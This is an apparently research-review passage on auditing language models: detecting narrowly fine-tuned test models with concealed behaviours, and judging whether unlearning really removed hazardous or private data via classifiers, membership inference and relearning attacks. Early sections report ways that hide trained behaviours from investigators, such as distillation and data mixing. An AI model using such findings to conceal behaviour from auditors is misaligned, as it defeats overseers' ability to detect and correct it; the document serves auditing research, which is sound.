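Test models with a known change may also be easier to recognise than real ones, because researchers usually train them intensively on one narrow subject. Minder and colleagues examined this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, using 33 such models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some stated false facts as true, and others gave bad medical advice.

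One study ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts, averaged the difference in their internal activity over the first five tokens, and translated that difference into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words were about cooking. Adding the difference to the model's activity while it wrote produced text that resembled the training data. An agent based on GPT-5 used both results to guess the purpose of the training. When it could also ask each model five questions, it got the broad purpose right for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models got 39% right, even with 50 questions.

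Minder and colleagues found a weaker trace after training on a moderately specialised subject, and little or none after broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chat assistant. They suspect that the trace comes from overfitting. When every training example is about baking, a model can predict the examples better by always favouring baking. When they removed this tendency, all three models they tested got worse at predicting the training documents, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text.

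These traces are in activations, which a discriminator that uses only answers has no access to, so they don't explain the 98%. They still suggest that success on narrowly trained test models may not carry over to a commercial model that developed an unwanted behaviour during months of varied training.

Minder and colleagues tried to reduce the traces by mixing ordinary text into a set of 40,000 training documents. Adding a tenth as much ordinary text weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts, the agents on average no longer identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning. But the models, especially the small Llama, also learned the false facts less firmly, so the traces may have weakened partly because the behaviour did.

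In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to build 61 models with about a billion parameters each. They adjusted the training until the models in each family showed the behaviour about equally often. In eight comparisons using one method of reading activations, they tested the effect of adding an equal amount of unrelated training data. It made the behaviour substantially harder to identify in two comparisons and easier in two, and made little difference in the other four. Training a different model on a test model's answers hid the behaviour better. Investigators identified it in these copies 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for directly trained models.

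Mixing can even add artifacts to the text. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) used a discriminator to check how natural their test models were. A judge saw a few examples of mathematical reasoning from a test model and its original, then had to decide which had written each new solution. For 80 published test models, the judge's average score corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 77%, although the trained behaviour had nothing to do with mathematics.

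Wang and colleagues trained test models to have biases about patients' age, sex or race. Mixing in chat data, which was meant to make the models more realistic, made their reasoning easier to recognise in all six comparisons. It gave a discriminator new cues unrelated to the bias. With one collection of chat data, 11.1% of the solutions used bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. With another, the solutions had half as many lines as the original's. Wang and colleagues had more success with shrinking the change that training had made to the weights. When they scaled this change to 80% of its full size, one model showed its bias about as often as before, and smaller changes made its reasoning harder to tell from the original's.

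### Checks before using a detector on a new model

A detector that learned from some models needs to pass three checks before anyone relies on its verdict about another.

| Model to test | Right answer | What a mistake suggests |
|---|---|---|
| An unmodified model from a new family, or a much larger one | no concealment | The detector learned what its training models sound like |
| A concealing model with a new topic and a new style of prompt | concealment | The detector learned the old topics or a shared template |
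| A model fine-tuned in the same way on harmless data | no concealment | The detector learned to recognise fine-tuning, or the damage it does |

The *unseen models* should include unmodified ones, as the Llama3-70B case shows. If the auditor has the suspect model's original version, comparing the detector's scores for the two is safer than using a fixed cutoff, because a detector that gives high scores to everything large Llamas write will give them to the original too. In this comparison, the detector serves as the behaviour function in Richter and colleagues' test.

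Testing a detector on unseen topics is a weak check if everything else stays the same. *Rift* (2026) used lies about geography to train a detector that reads activations. The detector then perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But every lie came from a prompt that proposed a game of fiction, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question. As the paper acknowledges, the detector may have learned to recognise the prompt template. A better test would change the topic and the template separately, and then both together.

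*Harmless changes* are the check missing from the concealment study. They matter most for a fine-tuned model, because the auditor already knows it has been fine-tuned. The best example is a matched control like Kaplan's 0% dose, together with models that have learned a new persona, language or format. *CANARY* ran a check of this kind with its legal persona and random tokens. When harmful examples made up a fifth of the training data, the model gave harmful answers to 8 of 30 test prompts, even with the effect of the training artificially amplified. The harmless alternatives led to harmful answers on 0 of 30, which is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%.

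For all three checks, the number of models matters more than the number of answers from each. A thousand stories from one harmless model are enough to measure precisely how the detector treats that model, but they provide almost no evidence about how it treats other harmless models. If a detector raises no false alarms on five independently chosen harmless models, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With no false alarms on 20 models, that limit falls to 14%.

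## Telling an unlearned model from the original

Developers usually make a model unlearn something by training it further, so a detector that flags every fine-tuned model will also flag most unlearned ones. Chen and colleagues found that classifiers can recognise unlearning even from answers on unrelated subjects, but those classifiers may be detecting the further training rather than the unlearning itself.

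The study used four chat models: Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-34B, where the last number is the parameter count in billions. The researchers applied two unlearning methods meant to remove hazardous knowledge of subjects such as biology and computer security, then trained classifiers to tell the unlearned models from the originals.

### Two ways to make a model forget

Both methods train the model to make this sum as small as possible:

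loss = forget term + λ × retain term

The forget term shrinks as the model stops responding normally to the unwanted material. The retain term grows if the model changes on ordinary text, and λ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

*Representation misdirection for unlearning*, or RMU, changes the model's internal activations. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* gives its two terms:

forget term = ‖a′ − c·u‖², on hazardous text

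retain term = ‖a′ − a‖², on ordinary text

Here a′ is the modified model's activation at a chosen layer and a is the original's. The direction u is random but fixed throughout training, and c is a large number. Training moves the activations for all hazardous texts towards the same meaningless point, whatever their subject, so the later layers receive little useful information.

*Negative preference optimization*, or NPO, changes probabilities. Let r be the probability that the modified model gives to a hazardous text, divided by the probability that the original gives to it. The forget term is

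−(2/β) log σ(−β log r) = (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

where σ is the logistic function and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The term shrinks as r does, so training makes the text less likely. An older method, *gradient ascent*, pushes the log-probability down with constant force and can ruin the rest of the model. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) describes NPO as the more stable alternative, and the formula shows why. NPO's force is 2r^β/(1 + r^β) times that of gradient ascent. The two are equal at the start, when r = 1, but with β = 1, NPO's force has fallen to 18% by the time the text is ten times less likely. A smaller β keeps the force high for longer.

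Liu notes in *Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that NPO uses the forget data only as negative examples. The forget term therefore gives the model no example of what to write instead, which may be one reason NPO models can become incoherent.

### Accuracy on related and unrelated prompts

The prompts came from three collections. WMDP has multiple-choice questions on the hazardous subjects, MMLU has exam questions on many subjects, and UltraChat has ordinary conversations. Chen and colleagues classified the text by converting each answer into numbers with LLM2vec, the embedding model Sun and colleagues also used, and passing those numbers to a small neural network. The table shows the percentage of answers the classifier matched to the correct version, original or RMU. Random guessing would score 50%.

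| Model | Prompts used to train the classifier | WMDP | MMLU | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | half WMDP, half MMLU | 94.4 | 95.8 | 87.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | half WMDP, half MMLU | 93.2 | 78.9 | 67.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | WMDP only | 95.5 | 51.8 | 55.2 |

For the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, the text classifier's accuracy on MMLU prompts was only 54%. NPO was much easier to detect on the same small model, where the classifier reached 99–100% on all three kinds of prompt. The study's headline figure of over 90% on unrelated prompts therefore holds for text from some unlearned models but not others.

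The 54% accuracy is probably still better than guessing. The percentages in the table all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 710, which suggests test sets of that size. With 710 answers, a classifier would reach 54% on identical models only about 2% of the time. But the lower bound this accuracy gives on the total variation distance is at most 0.08, compared with about 0.92 for Yi-34B on the same kind of prompt.

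Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to detect. The results for RMU fit this, but each model comes from a different family. Zephyr and Llama are almost the same size, yet detection accuracy on MMLU differs by 25 points between them, so something besides size must matter a good deal. The same method may change some models more than others. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) found in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* that RMU barely changed the internals of Qwen3-32B, which is nearly as large as Yi-34B. A fairer test of size would use several models from one family and check that each had lost about the same amount of knowledge.

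### Why training on hazardous prompts was not enough

The last two rows of the table differ only in the prompts used to train the classifier. Training on WMDP alone slightly improved accuracy on WMDP, but accuracy on MMLU fell from 78.9% to 51.8%, which is indistinguishable from chance. On UltraChat it fell to 55.2%, slightly above chance.

The likely reason is that unlearned models often write incoherently about the removed subjects. Chen and colleagues used GPT-2, a small, old language model, to measure how predictable Yi-34B's answers were. Predictability differed clearly between the original and RMU versions on hazardous questions, but hardly at all on unrelated ones. A classifier trained only on hazardous questions can succeed by recognising incoherence, which doesn't help when both models write fluently.

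On questions unrelated to the unlearned material, the classifier has to use another cue, which can be very hard for a person to see. For example, when asked which of several methods were spatial clustering algorithms, the original and unlearned versions of Yi-34B both gave the right answer with a sensible explanation.

The classifier learned this cue only when its training included unrelated questions. Part of the cue seems to be specific to exam questions, because accuracy was lower on UltraChat, which was not in the training data. MMLU also partly overlaps with the removed material, since it includes virology, college biology and computer security. Those are only three of its 57 subjects, so they can't explain an accuracy of 96%, but the overlap is another reason to give more weight to the UltraChat results.

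An evaluator who wants to detect unlearning from ordinary conversations should therefore train the classifier on ordinary conversations. The accuracies alone don't show whether the classifier relies on length, word choice or something else, but the controls described earlier would help determine this.

### Signs of unlearning inside the model

Chen and colleagues also gave classifiers the *pre-logit activations*, the last internal numbers a model computes before it scores each possible next token. With these, they report accuracy above 99% for the RMU versions of all four models. RMU is therefore easy to detect with access to a model's internals, even when the model's text shows few signs of it.

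This is less impressive than it looks because a classifier that reads each model's own activations could score nearly 100% after any change to the weights.

Tests on other models partly address this objection. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on one model and its RMU version, then tested it on another model and its RMU version. Classifiers trained on Zephyr, Qwen and Yi transferred reasonably well, but those trained on Llama transferred poorly. A classifier that works on a new model must have learned something that RMU does to several models. But all the unlearned models in this test were made with RMU, so the classifier may still have learned to recognise the method rather than the missing knowledge.

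To see where the difference lies, the researchers used *singular value decomposition*, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. They subtracted the average activation, found the main direction of variation, and compared where the original and unlearned models' activations fell along it. For NPO, a shift was visible at the last layer. For RMU, a shift was visible in earlier layers, including layer 13 of Yi-34B, but not at the last. RMU directly changes weights in some of the early layers, so a shift there is expected.

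The last layer of RMU's Zephyr was harder to explain, because the classifier could separate the two versions although the main direction showed no shift. For this layer, Chen and colleagues used *supervised UMAP*. Ordinary UMAP draws points with thousands of coordinates on a flat map, keeping similar points together. The supervised version also uses the labels, and pulls points with the same label towards each other. The map showed two clearly separate groups, which the researchers take as a sign that the difference lies on a curved surface within the activations.

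Such a map is weak evidence, because a method that uses the labels can separate groups that don't differ. Suppose the map shows 3,000 answers from each version, the number of questions in the analysis of Yi-34B. Zephyr's activations have 4,096 coordinates, so a flat boundary between the groups has many possible directions. Even if the labels on these 6,000 points were random, a flat boundary could almost certainly separate them perfectly, and a curved boundary is even more flexible.

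The researchers could check the map by fitting it to half of the answers and placing the other half on it without using their labels. They could also shuffle the labels and redraw the map. The classifier's accuracy on held-out answers is better evidence that the activations differ, and the map adds little.

### Removed, suppressed or damaged?

A classifier could reliably recognise the unlearned model for several reasons. The model may have lost the targeted knowledge, or kept it but stopped expressing it. Unlearning may also have made the model's writing worse in general, or the classifier may have picked up on a change that any further training would cause.

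Ataee and Triantafillou provide evidence on the first three possibilities. They applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on hazardous questions and on neighbouring subjects such as virology. They then ran a *relearning attack*, a small amount of further training meant to restore the knowledge. The table shows four of the methods. The losses are percentages of the original accuracy, and the last column is in percentage points.

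| Method | Loss on hazardous questions | Loss on neighbouring subjects | Regained on hazardous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | 0.1% | 1.6% | less than 1 |
| RMU | 48.4% | 27.9% | 27.4 |
| Adaptive-RMU, a variant | 53.9% | 49.2% | 30.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 55.1% | 57.4% | about 1 at most |

ATU barely changed the model. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy on hazardous questions by a relative 55.1%, to 25%, which is chance with four options, so the original must have scored about 56%. RMU lowered accuracy from that level to 29%, and relearning restored roughly all of the lost accuracy.

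Relearning can also teach a model facts it never knew, so recovery alone doesn't prove that the knowledge was still there. But the same training barely improved the ATU model, which suggests that the training taught little new information. Most of what RMU seemed to remove was probably still in the model.

*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* also recovered much of the accuracy that RMU and NPO models had lost, and *Unlearning Isn’t Deletion* (2025) found that original behaviour was often easy to restore. Liu compares this kind of unlearning to a boy hiding the rubbish in his room after being told to take it out. An evaluator who only asks direct questions can miss information the model still holds. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) recommends trying other ways to reach the same information, such as asking in another language, though no number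 of failed attempts can prove that it is inaccessible.

The gradient-ascent model didn't recover, but this was hardly a success, because its perplexity on ordinary text rose about a thousandfold and it had also lost much of its general ability. A classifier could recognise such a model from almost any answer.

General damage probably also explains much of the near-perfect accuracy on NPO text. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* describes an NPO model that wrote incoherently whatever the prompt. But the damage depends on how a developer applies NPO. In Ataee and Triantafillou's tests, it raised perplexity on ordinary text by only about 10%, but made text on neighbouring subjects far less predictable.

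Even on hazardous questions, missing knowledge is probably not the main cue. If the original answers 56% of them correctly and the RMU version 29%, a classifier that only checks whether each answer is right can reach at most about 64% accuracy. Chen and colleagues' text classifier reached 93% on Llama-3.1-8B. Their RMU model may have lost more knowledge than Ataee and Triantafillou's, and a full answer reveals more than a choice among four options. But incoherent writing would easily account for the large gap between 64% and 93%.

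### The missing matched control

Chen and colleagues mainly compare each original model with its unlearned version, without a matched control, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of unlearning from that of further training in general. Further training could have a large effect, as it did on the models that Modarres and colleagues trained briefly on mathematics.

Repeating RMU's training with only the retain term would not give a useful control, because the model wouldn't change. The retain term measures the distance from the original model's activations, which is zero before training starts.

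A better control is to apply RMU to a harmless subject, such as gardening, with the same settings and number of steps. If a classifier trained on the original and the hazard-unlearned model also labels the gardening model "unlearned", it is detecting RMU rather than the loss of hazardous knowledge. A second control, an ordinary fine-tuned model, tests whether the classifier is just detecting further training.

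### Detectable and successful are different things

The table gives a plausible example of each combination, for a classifier that sees only answers on unrelated subjects.

| | Knowledge gone | Knowledge still in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | A model retrained from scratch without the data, starting from different random weights | An RMU model that recovers the knowledge after brief relearning |
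| Not detectable | A model that has lost one invented biography and otherwise answers as before | A model that the unlearning method barely changed |

The retrained model never saw the data, but it may still write slightly differently from the original. Suzuki and colleagues could identify small models with better-than-chance accuracy even when the models differed only in their random seed. So a classifier's high accuracy doesn't mean that unlearning has failed, and the RMU example shows that it doesn't mean unlearning has succeeded either.

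Low accuracy is also ambiguous. If only one prompt in a thousand concerns the forgotten biography, and nothing else has changed, a classifier can be at most 50.05% accurate. If the model still remembers the biography, the classifier would be 50% accurate. Examining the model's internals may not resolve the ambiguity. When Ataee and Triantafillou tested unlearning on TOFU, a collection of invented biographies, most runs left almost no internal change in the Llama and Zephyr models. They note that the removal could have needed only a small change, or it could have failed.

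If the original model answers questions about the forgotten subject correctly, a model that has really lost the knowledge can't keep giving the same answers, so successful unlearning must change them. But changed answers don't prove that the knowledge is gone, because a model that has only learned to refuse will also answer differently.

### Detectability as a weakness

Chen and colleagues regard high classifier accuracy as a vulnerability, because someone who learns that a model has undergone unlearning can focus on recovering what it was meant to forget. They also used statistics of the model's output, such as its uncertainty about the next token, to identify which prompts belonged to the forget set, with more than 70% accuracy.

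*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) attacks models that have learned to refuse questions about the forgotten material. The attacker collects names and question templates from retained data, combines them, and looks for unusual refusals. The attacker needs only text access to the model. If a model answers questions about every local doctor except one, the refusal suggests that the doctor's data were in the forget set. The usual measures of forgetting didn't predict which models were vulnerable to this attack.

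In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues studied 258 unlearned models and identified forget-set examples with up to 99% accuracy. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* shows that even retraining from scratch can leak information, because an attacker with access to the models from before and after can compare their output scores to help extract the removed data.

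How much it matters that a classifier can tell an unlearned model from the original depends on why the developer removed the data. *The Term “Machine Unlearning” Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) distinguishes several goals that are all called unlearning, including privacy, safety and copyright. If a company has announced that it removed hazardous biology, a classifier that confirms the removal reveals little. But if a person asked for private records to be removed, even the fact that they were once in the training data may be sensitive.

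The vulnerability is well supported for attackers who can compare a model with its original or who have a list of likely secrets to try. It is less certain that a classifier could pick out unlearned models from a large public collection, where many models have been further trained in other ways. If one fine-tuned model in a hundred has undergone unlearning and the classifier flags every fine-tuned model, 99 of every 100 flags are false. Collecting more answers from each model won't help, because the classifier will still mistake other fine-tuning for unlearning, only with higher confidence.

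## Testing whether unlearning removed the data

A classifier that compares an unlearned model with its original can show that something changed, but not that the data are gone. Unlearning is defined by a different comparison, between the unlearned model and a *retrained model*, which a developer trains from scratch on everything except the forget set. If unlearning has worked perfectly, nobody can tell these two models apart.

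Training is partly random, so two retrained models also differ a little from each other, and the definition has to compare distributions of models. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, give a common formal version. Unlearning is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from retraining if, for every set T of possible models,

Pr[unlearned model is in T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in T] + δ

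and the same holds with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical. If only ε is zero, δ is an upper limit on the total variation distance. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, even a perfect classifier could be right at most 52.5% of the time.

Nobody can check this directly for a large language model, because that would require retraining it many times, and retraining it even once is usually too expensive. Researchers instead test particular consequences of the definition.

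### A guessing game

*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes the test as a game. A *challenger* trains the model and applies the unlearning method, and an *adversary* looks for what is left of the data.

1. The challenger trains a model, chooses a forget set from its training data, and makes the model unlearn it.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. For heads, they pick a record from the forget set. For tails, they pick one from the same source that the model never trained on.
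3. The adversary receives the record and the unlearned model, and guesses which kind of record it is.

The adversary knows the training and unlearning methods and can collect more data from the same source. If the unlearned model treats forgotten records exactly as it treats new ones, the adversary can only guess, and will be right half the time.

The adversary in this game classifies records, while a discriminator classifies models. *Membership inference* is the task of determining whether a given text was in a model's training set, and a method for doing this is called a membership inference attack. The two tasks can give opposite results. A discriminator may recognise an unlearned model by its style even when no trace of the forgotten records remains, or it may miss a single retained record that a membership inference attack might find.

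Attacks designed for ordinary models need some adjustment to work on unlearned ones. They usually rely on a model predicting its training texts unusually well. After aggressive unlearning, a model may predict a forgotten text unusually *badly*. This also reveals that the text was in the training data, but an unadjusted attack would classify it as new.

### Why averaged attacks are too optimistic

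The attacks that need the least compute apply one rule to every record, such as "forgotten if the model's confidence in the right answer exceeds 60%". This works poorly because some records are much easier to predict than others. Suppose that models which never saw a record have a confidence that varies by record, spread evenly between 10% and 90%, and that unlearned models are always five percentage points more confident. The best single cutoff would be right only 53% of the time, while an adversary who knows what confidence to expect for each record could be right every time.

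Hayes and colleagues built such an attack, U-LiRA, which works out a separate rule for each record:

1. Train many models on data that include the record, have each unlearn it, and note each model's confidence p in the right answer, rescaled as log(p / (1 − p)).
2. Do the same with many models that never trained on the record.
3. Fit a normal curve to each group of results.
4. Measure the audited model's confidence and compare the heights of the two curves at that point.

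Suppose the rescaled confidence averages 2 in the models that unlearned the record and 1 in those that never saw it, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. If the audited model scores 1.8, the first group's curve is about 3.3 times as high at that score as the second group's. The attack therefore gives a probability of 77% that the model once trained on the record.

The researchers tested this on small image classifiers. They trained 256 models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and had each model unlearn 40 different sets of 200 images, which produced 10,240 unlearned models. For every image in the chosen class, the attack could use 128 models that had unlearned it and 128 that were never trained on it.

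Before unlearning, U-LiRA and the best averaged attack were both right more than 78% of the time. After the two most effective unlearning methods, the averaged attack was right less than 55% of the time, but U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. For example, if the averaged attack scored 54%, U-LiRA would score 58–62%. The averaged attack alone would therefore make unlearning look more successful than it was. The two attacks ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, though, so the averaged attack, which takes less compute, may still be useful for choosing a method.

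Even a strong attack's average accuracy can hide serious failures. If a model perfectly forgets 990 of 1,000 people but an adversary can always identify the other ten, the average accuracy is 50.5%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Hayes and colleagues found that every unlearning method they tested made some forgotten images easier to identify than before. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) therefore audits the most vulnerable training texts instead of randomly chosen ones. This is a better test for privacy, because forgetting other people's records doesn't protect a person whose own record leaks.

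Unlearning can also expose people who did not ask for their data to be removed. One unlearning method made U-LiRA more successful on nearly 70% of the images that remained in the training set. This is probably because many methods train the model further on the remaining data, so it memorises them more firmly. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) also found that, in an image classifier, unlearning made many retained examples easier to identify.

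### The same attack on a language model

Hayes and colleagues repeated the test on PaLM 2, an older Google language model. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary instructions and 300 invented examples: 100 random strings, 100 pieces of private information such as a named person's salary, and 100 false answers. After checking that the model had memorised all 300, they made it unlearn one group at a time.

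One method trained the model further on the data it was meant to keep. U-LiRA's accuracy stayed at 80% or more for the private information and the false answers. For the random strings, it fell to its lowest point after two passes through the data, but returned to its level before unlearning by the tenth pass. By then, the model had become so bad at predicting these strings that they stood out from strings it had never seen.

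Stopping unlearning at the right moment is difficult because each record needs a different amount. The researchers tried dropping each random string from unlearning once the model predicted it no better than a string it hadn't been trained on. The attack was still over 75% accurate, because unlearning the remaining strings kept lowering the probabilities of the ones already dropped.

The comparison in this experiment differs slightly from the one the definition requires. The reference models had trained only on the 1,000 ordinary instructions. The unlearned models had also trained on the two groups of invented examples they were supposed to keep, 200 in total, as a true retrained model would have. Those examples probably had little effect on how well the model predicted an unrelated group, but the accuracy may be slightly too high as a measure of failed unlearning.

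### Which record did the developer remove?

An attacker who can't recover a forgotten fact may still want to know what the developer tried to remove. Deepak and colleagues report 99% accuracy at identifying it, but that result depends on access to the model's weights. *FUMA*, another version of the same study by Mou, Deepak and colleagues, describes the experiment in detail. They had Llama-2 7B unlearn one question and its answer, then gave the attacker five questions on the same topic, including the unlearned one. The table shows how often each attack's first choice was right.

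| Attack | Access needed | Right first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | none | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 reads the model's answers | text | 22.5% |
| Prediction error over several sampled answers | token probabilities | 20.7% |
| Size of the gradient | weights | 34.6% |
| Gradient in the added weights relative to the rest | weights | 99.0% |

The *gradient* for a question shows how strongly each weight would change if the model trained on it. The unlearning used LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. For the unlearned question, the gradient was unusually large in the new weights compared with the old ones. The attack also worked without a short list of candidates. It picked the three most suspicious topics, searched their questions, and found the unlearned one among 2,878 in 27 of 30 models.

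This is strong evidence that unlearning can leave traces in the weights, but the setting favours the attacker. The developers trained for 600 passes on one question, and the best attack needs access to the LoRA weights separately. Merging them into the original weights before release would remove the easy comparison, though other traces might remain. Attacks that used only the model's text output had results consistent with chance.

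### Winning without looking at the model

In the guessing game, forgotten and unseen records must come from the same source. Otherwise, an adversary can win by recognising the source, and the result is not evidence about the model.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) found this fault in eight published datasets for testing membership attacks, as reported in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. For each dataset they built a *blind* attack, which reads the records but never queries a model. All eight blind attacks beat the best published results. The table shows two of the datasets. *Members* are the records that were in the training data.

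| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | members found, with 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |

The members in WikiMIA are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and the non-members are pages from after the start of 2023. Just checking whether a page mentions a date from 2023 or later found 52.3% of the members, which was better than the published attack. A classifier using word counts found 94.7%.

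BookMIA has a similar problem. Its members are extracts from books that GPT-3 is known to have memorised, while its non-members are from books first published in 2023 or later. Part of the blind classifier's success came from recognising authors. When no author appeared in both its training and test sets, its AUC fell to 0.803, below the published attack's. But the published attack can use differences in period and subject too, so its higher score isn't clear evidence of memorisation.

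Narrowing the gap in dates helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. Das and colleagues compared research papers from February 2023 with ones from March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4", which came out that month, or "iccvfinalcopy", a term linked to a conference whose submission deadline was also in March.

An attack that queries the model could pick up the same differences, because a language model trained in 2022 will be worse at predicting an article about 2023, whether or not it has memorised anything from 2016. The published attacks may also detect some real memorisation, but tests on these datasets can't show whether they do.

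An audit of unlearning fails in the same way if the forget set is a newspaper's old articles and the unseen set is its recent ones. The best way to prevent this is to split a single collection at random and include only one half in the training data. Das and colleagues recommend testing attacks on models with this kind of clear split.

### The blind baseline as a control

When a random split isn't possible, the evaluator can measure how much of the attack's success comes from differences between the datasets. This serves the same purpose as the length-only classifiers described earlier. Das and colleagues do this by training a classifier on the records alone. The evaluator can also run the same attack on a model trained on neither dataset.

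Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model still contains traces of 1,000 news articles it was meant to unlearn, and uses 1,000 later articles for comparison. The attack classifies 72% of the 2,000 articles correctly. It scores 68% on a model that trained on none of them, so reporting only the 72% would badly overstate the evidence. The *excess accuracy*, the difference between the two scores, is 4 percentage points. If the two results were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 1.4 points, so the excess is probably not due to chance.

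The excess is evidence that the audited model responds differently to the forgotten articles, but it doesn't measure how much of them the model retains. If dates alone identified every article, the blind score would be 100% and the excess would be zero, even if the model could reproduce all 1,000 from memory. When the blind score is that high, the evaluator needs a better comparison set.

Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models*, used the second version of this control. They tested whether a whole table had been in the training set of a model that makes predictions from tables. The blind model was TabPFN-2.5, which had trained only on artificial tables. These are their attack's AUCs when the auditor has examples of tables that were and weren't in the training data.

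| Audited model | AUC on the audited model | AUC on the blind model |
|---|---|---|
| SAP-RPT-1-OSS | 0.994 | 0.689 |
| TabDPT | 0.695 | 0.611 |
| nanoTabPFN | 0.539 | 0.497 |
| Real-TabPFN-2.5 | 0.542 | 0.560 |

The control makes little difference to the conclusion about the first model, which clearly retains information about its training tables. It matters much more for TabDPT, where one result would look like a moderate leak without it. With logistic regression, a simpler classifier, the AUC was 0.675 on TabDPT and 0.686 on the blind model.

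The blind model differs from the audited ones in design as well as training data, so some of the excess could come from those differences. An ideal blind model would be identical to the audited model except that it had not been trained on the records in question. In an audit of unlearning, the retrained model fits this description.

### Missing a deletion that really happened

An evaluator can also make the opposite mistake and fail to recognise successful unlearning. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) show this in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*. They retrained the model without the chosen example, so each deletion was certain to be complete. They trained 502 models across two datasets and tested whether a membership attack could detect each deletion. It missed many. For 7.8% of the examples, the evaluator could detect the deletion only from internal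 activity beyond the part that determines the model's predictions. The researchers could not detect some deletions in any representation they tried.

A simpler experiment shows how an evaluator can miss a deletion. A model learns to produce all 256 combinations of 16 colours and 16 shapes equally often. The researchers retrain it without one combination, such as the red circle, and draw 1,020 samples.

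An evaluator who counts colours and shapes separately expects about 60 red items and 64 of each other colour. These counts vary by about 8 through chance, so a shortfall of four is too small to reveal that red circles are missing. An evaluator who counts combinations expects no red circles and about four of every other combination. A combination that the model can still produce will be absent from the sample only 1.8% of the time.

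Luo and colleagues call a deletion *covered* if the evaluator detects it at least 90% of the time and reports it no more than 5% of the time when any other single combination is missing instead. Given the same model outputs, the evaluator covered none of the 256 deletions using separate counts and all of them using counts of combinations.

The researchers also prove a limit on how many deletions an evaluator can tell apart. Suppose the evaluator reduces each result to d numbers and uses a weighted sum of them to score each of n possible deletions. Let ρ be the largest response to a wrong deletion, as a share of the smallest response to the right one. Then

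d ≥ n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²)

For ρ to be zero, meaning no response to wrong deletions, the evaluator needs as many numbers as there are deletions. The separate counts contain 30 independent numbers, because the 16 colour counts must add up to the sample size, and so must the 16 shape counts. With 256 deletions, ρ must therefore be at least 17%, whatever weights the evaluator chooses. In the experiment, ρ averaged 77.5% with separate counts and 0.4% with counts of combinations.

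A test can also miss incomplete deletions. If someone asks a company to remove Anna's and Ben's records, a test that checks only for Anna's will pass a model that still contains Ben's. In Luo and colleagues' experiment with pairs of records, all 120 deletion requests met a limit on false responses when every comparison involved unrelated deletions, but none met it after the researchers added comparisons in which only one of the two records was missing. Evaluators should therefore include partial deletions among their controls.

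In the same toy problem, gradient ascent and NPO also damaged combinations that should have been retained. For every request, the evaluator always reported both the requested combination and at least one retained combination as missing. An evaluator who checked only the requested combination would have given both methods a perfect score. Luo and colleagues say in their abstract that only retraining covered every deletion, but in their experiments five other configurations, out of 28, covered all 256 after longer training.

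### Similar predictions, different contents

An unlearned model can match a retrained model on the forgotten records and still differ from it elsewhere. Hsu and colleagues made tiny changes to images that a model had unlearned. The unlearned model still classified some of the altered images correctly when the retrained model didn't. With changes of one small size, this happened for more than 7% of the forgotten CIFAR-10 images. They also proved, under certain assumptions, that some disagreement near forgotten examples is nearly unavoidable when inputs have many dimensions and unlearning is approximate.

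Two retrained models will also disagree on some altered images. An evaluator using this test should count how often one retrained model recognises an image that another doesn't, and treat only a higher rate for the unlearned model as evidence of leftover knowledge.

A model's internal activity can retain information that no longer affects its answers. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* reports that many unlearning methods for classifiers mainly break the connection between the last layer's features and the final decision. The features still separate the forgotten classes well enough that a linear classifier trained on them recovers nearly the original accuracy. Adjusting only the final decision layer could also produce apparent forgetting.

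Low accuracy on forgotten classes is therefore weak evidence of removal. But a model that has never seen a zebra may also have features that separate zebras from horses, because it has learned about stripes from other pictures. The evaluator should therefore train the same linear classifier on the features of a model retrained without the forgotten data. Only higher accuracy on the unlearned model's features than on the retrained model's would suggest that information from the forgotten data remains.

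### Without a retrained model

Most evaluators of large language models don't have a model retrained without the record being tested, and the strongest membership attacks still require training such models. U-LiRA needs many of them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* that these attacks often take more computation than retraining.

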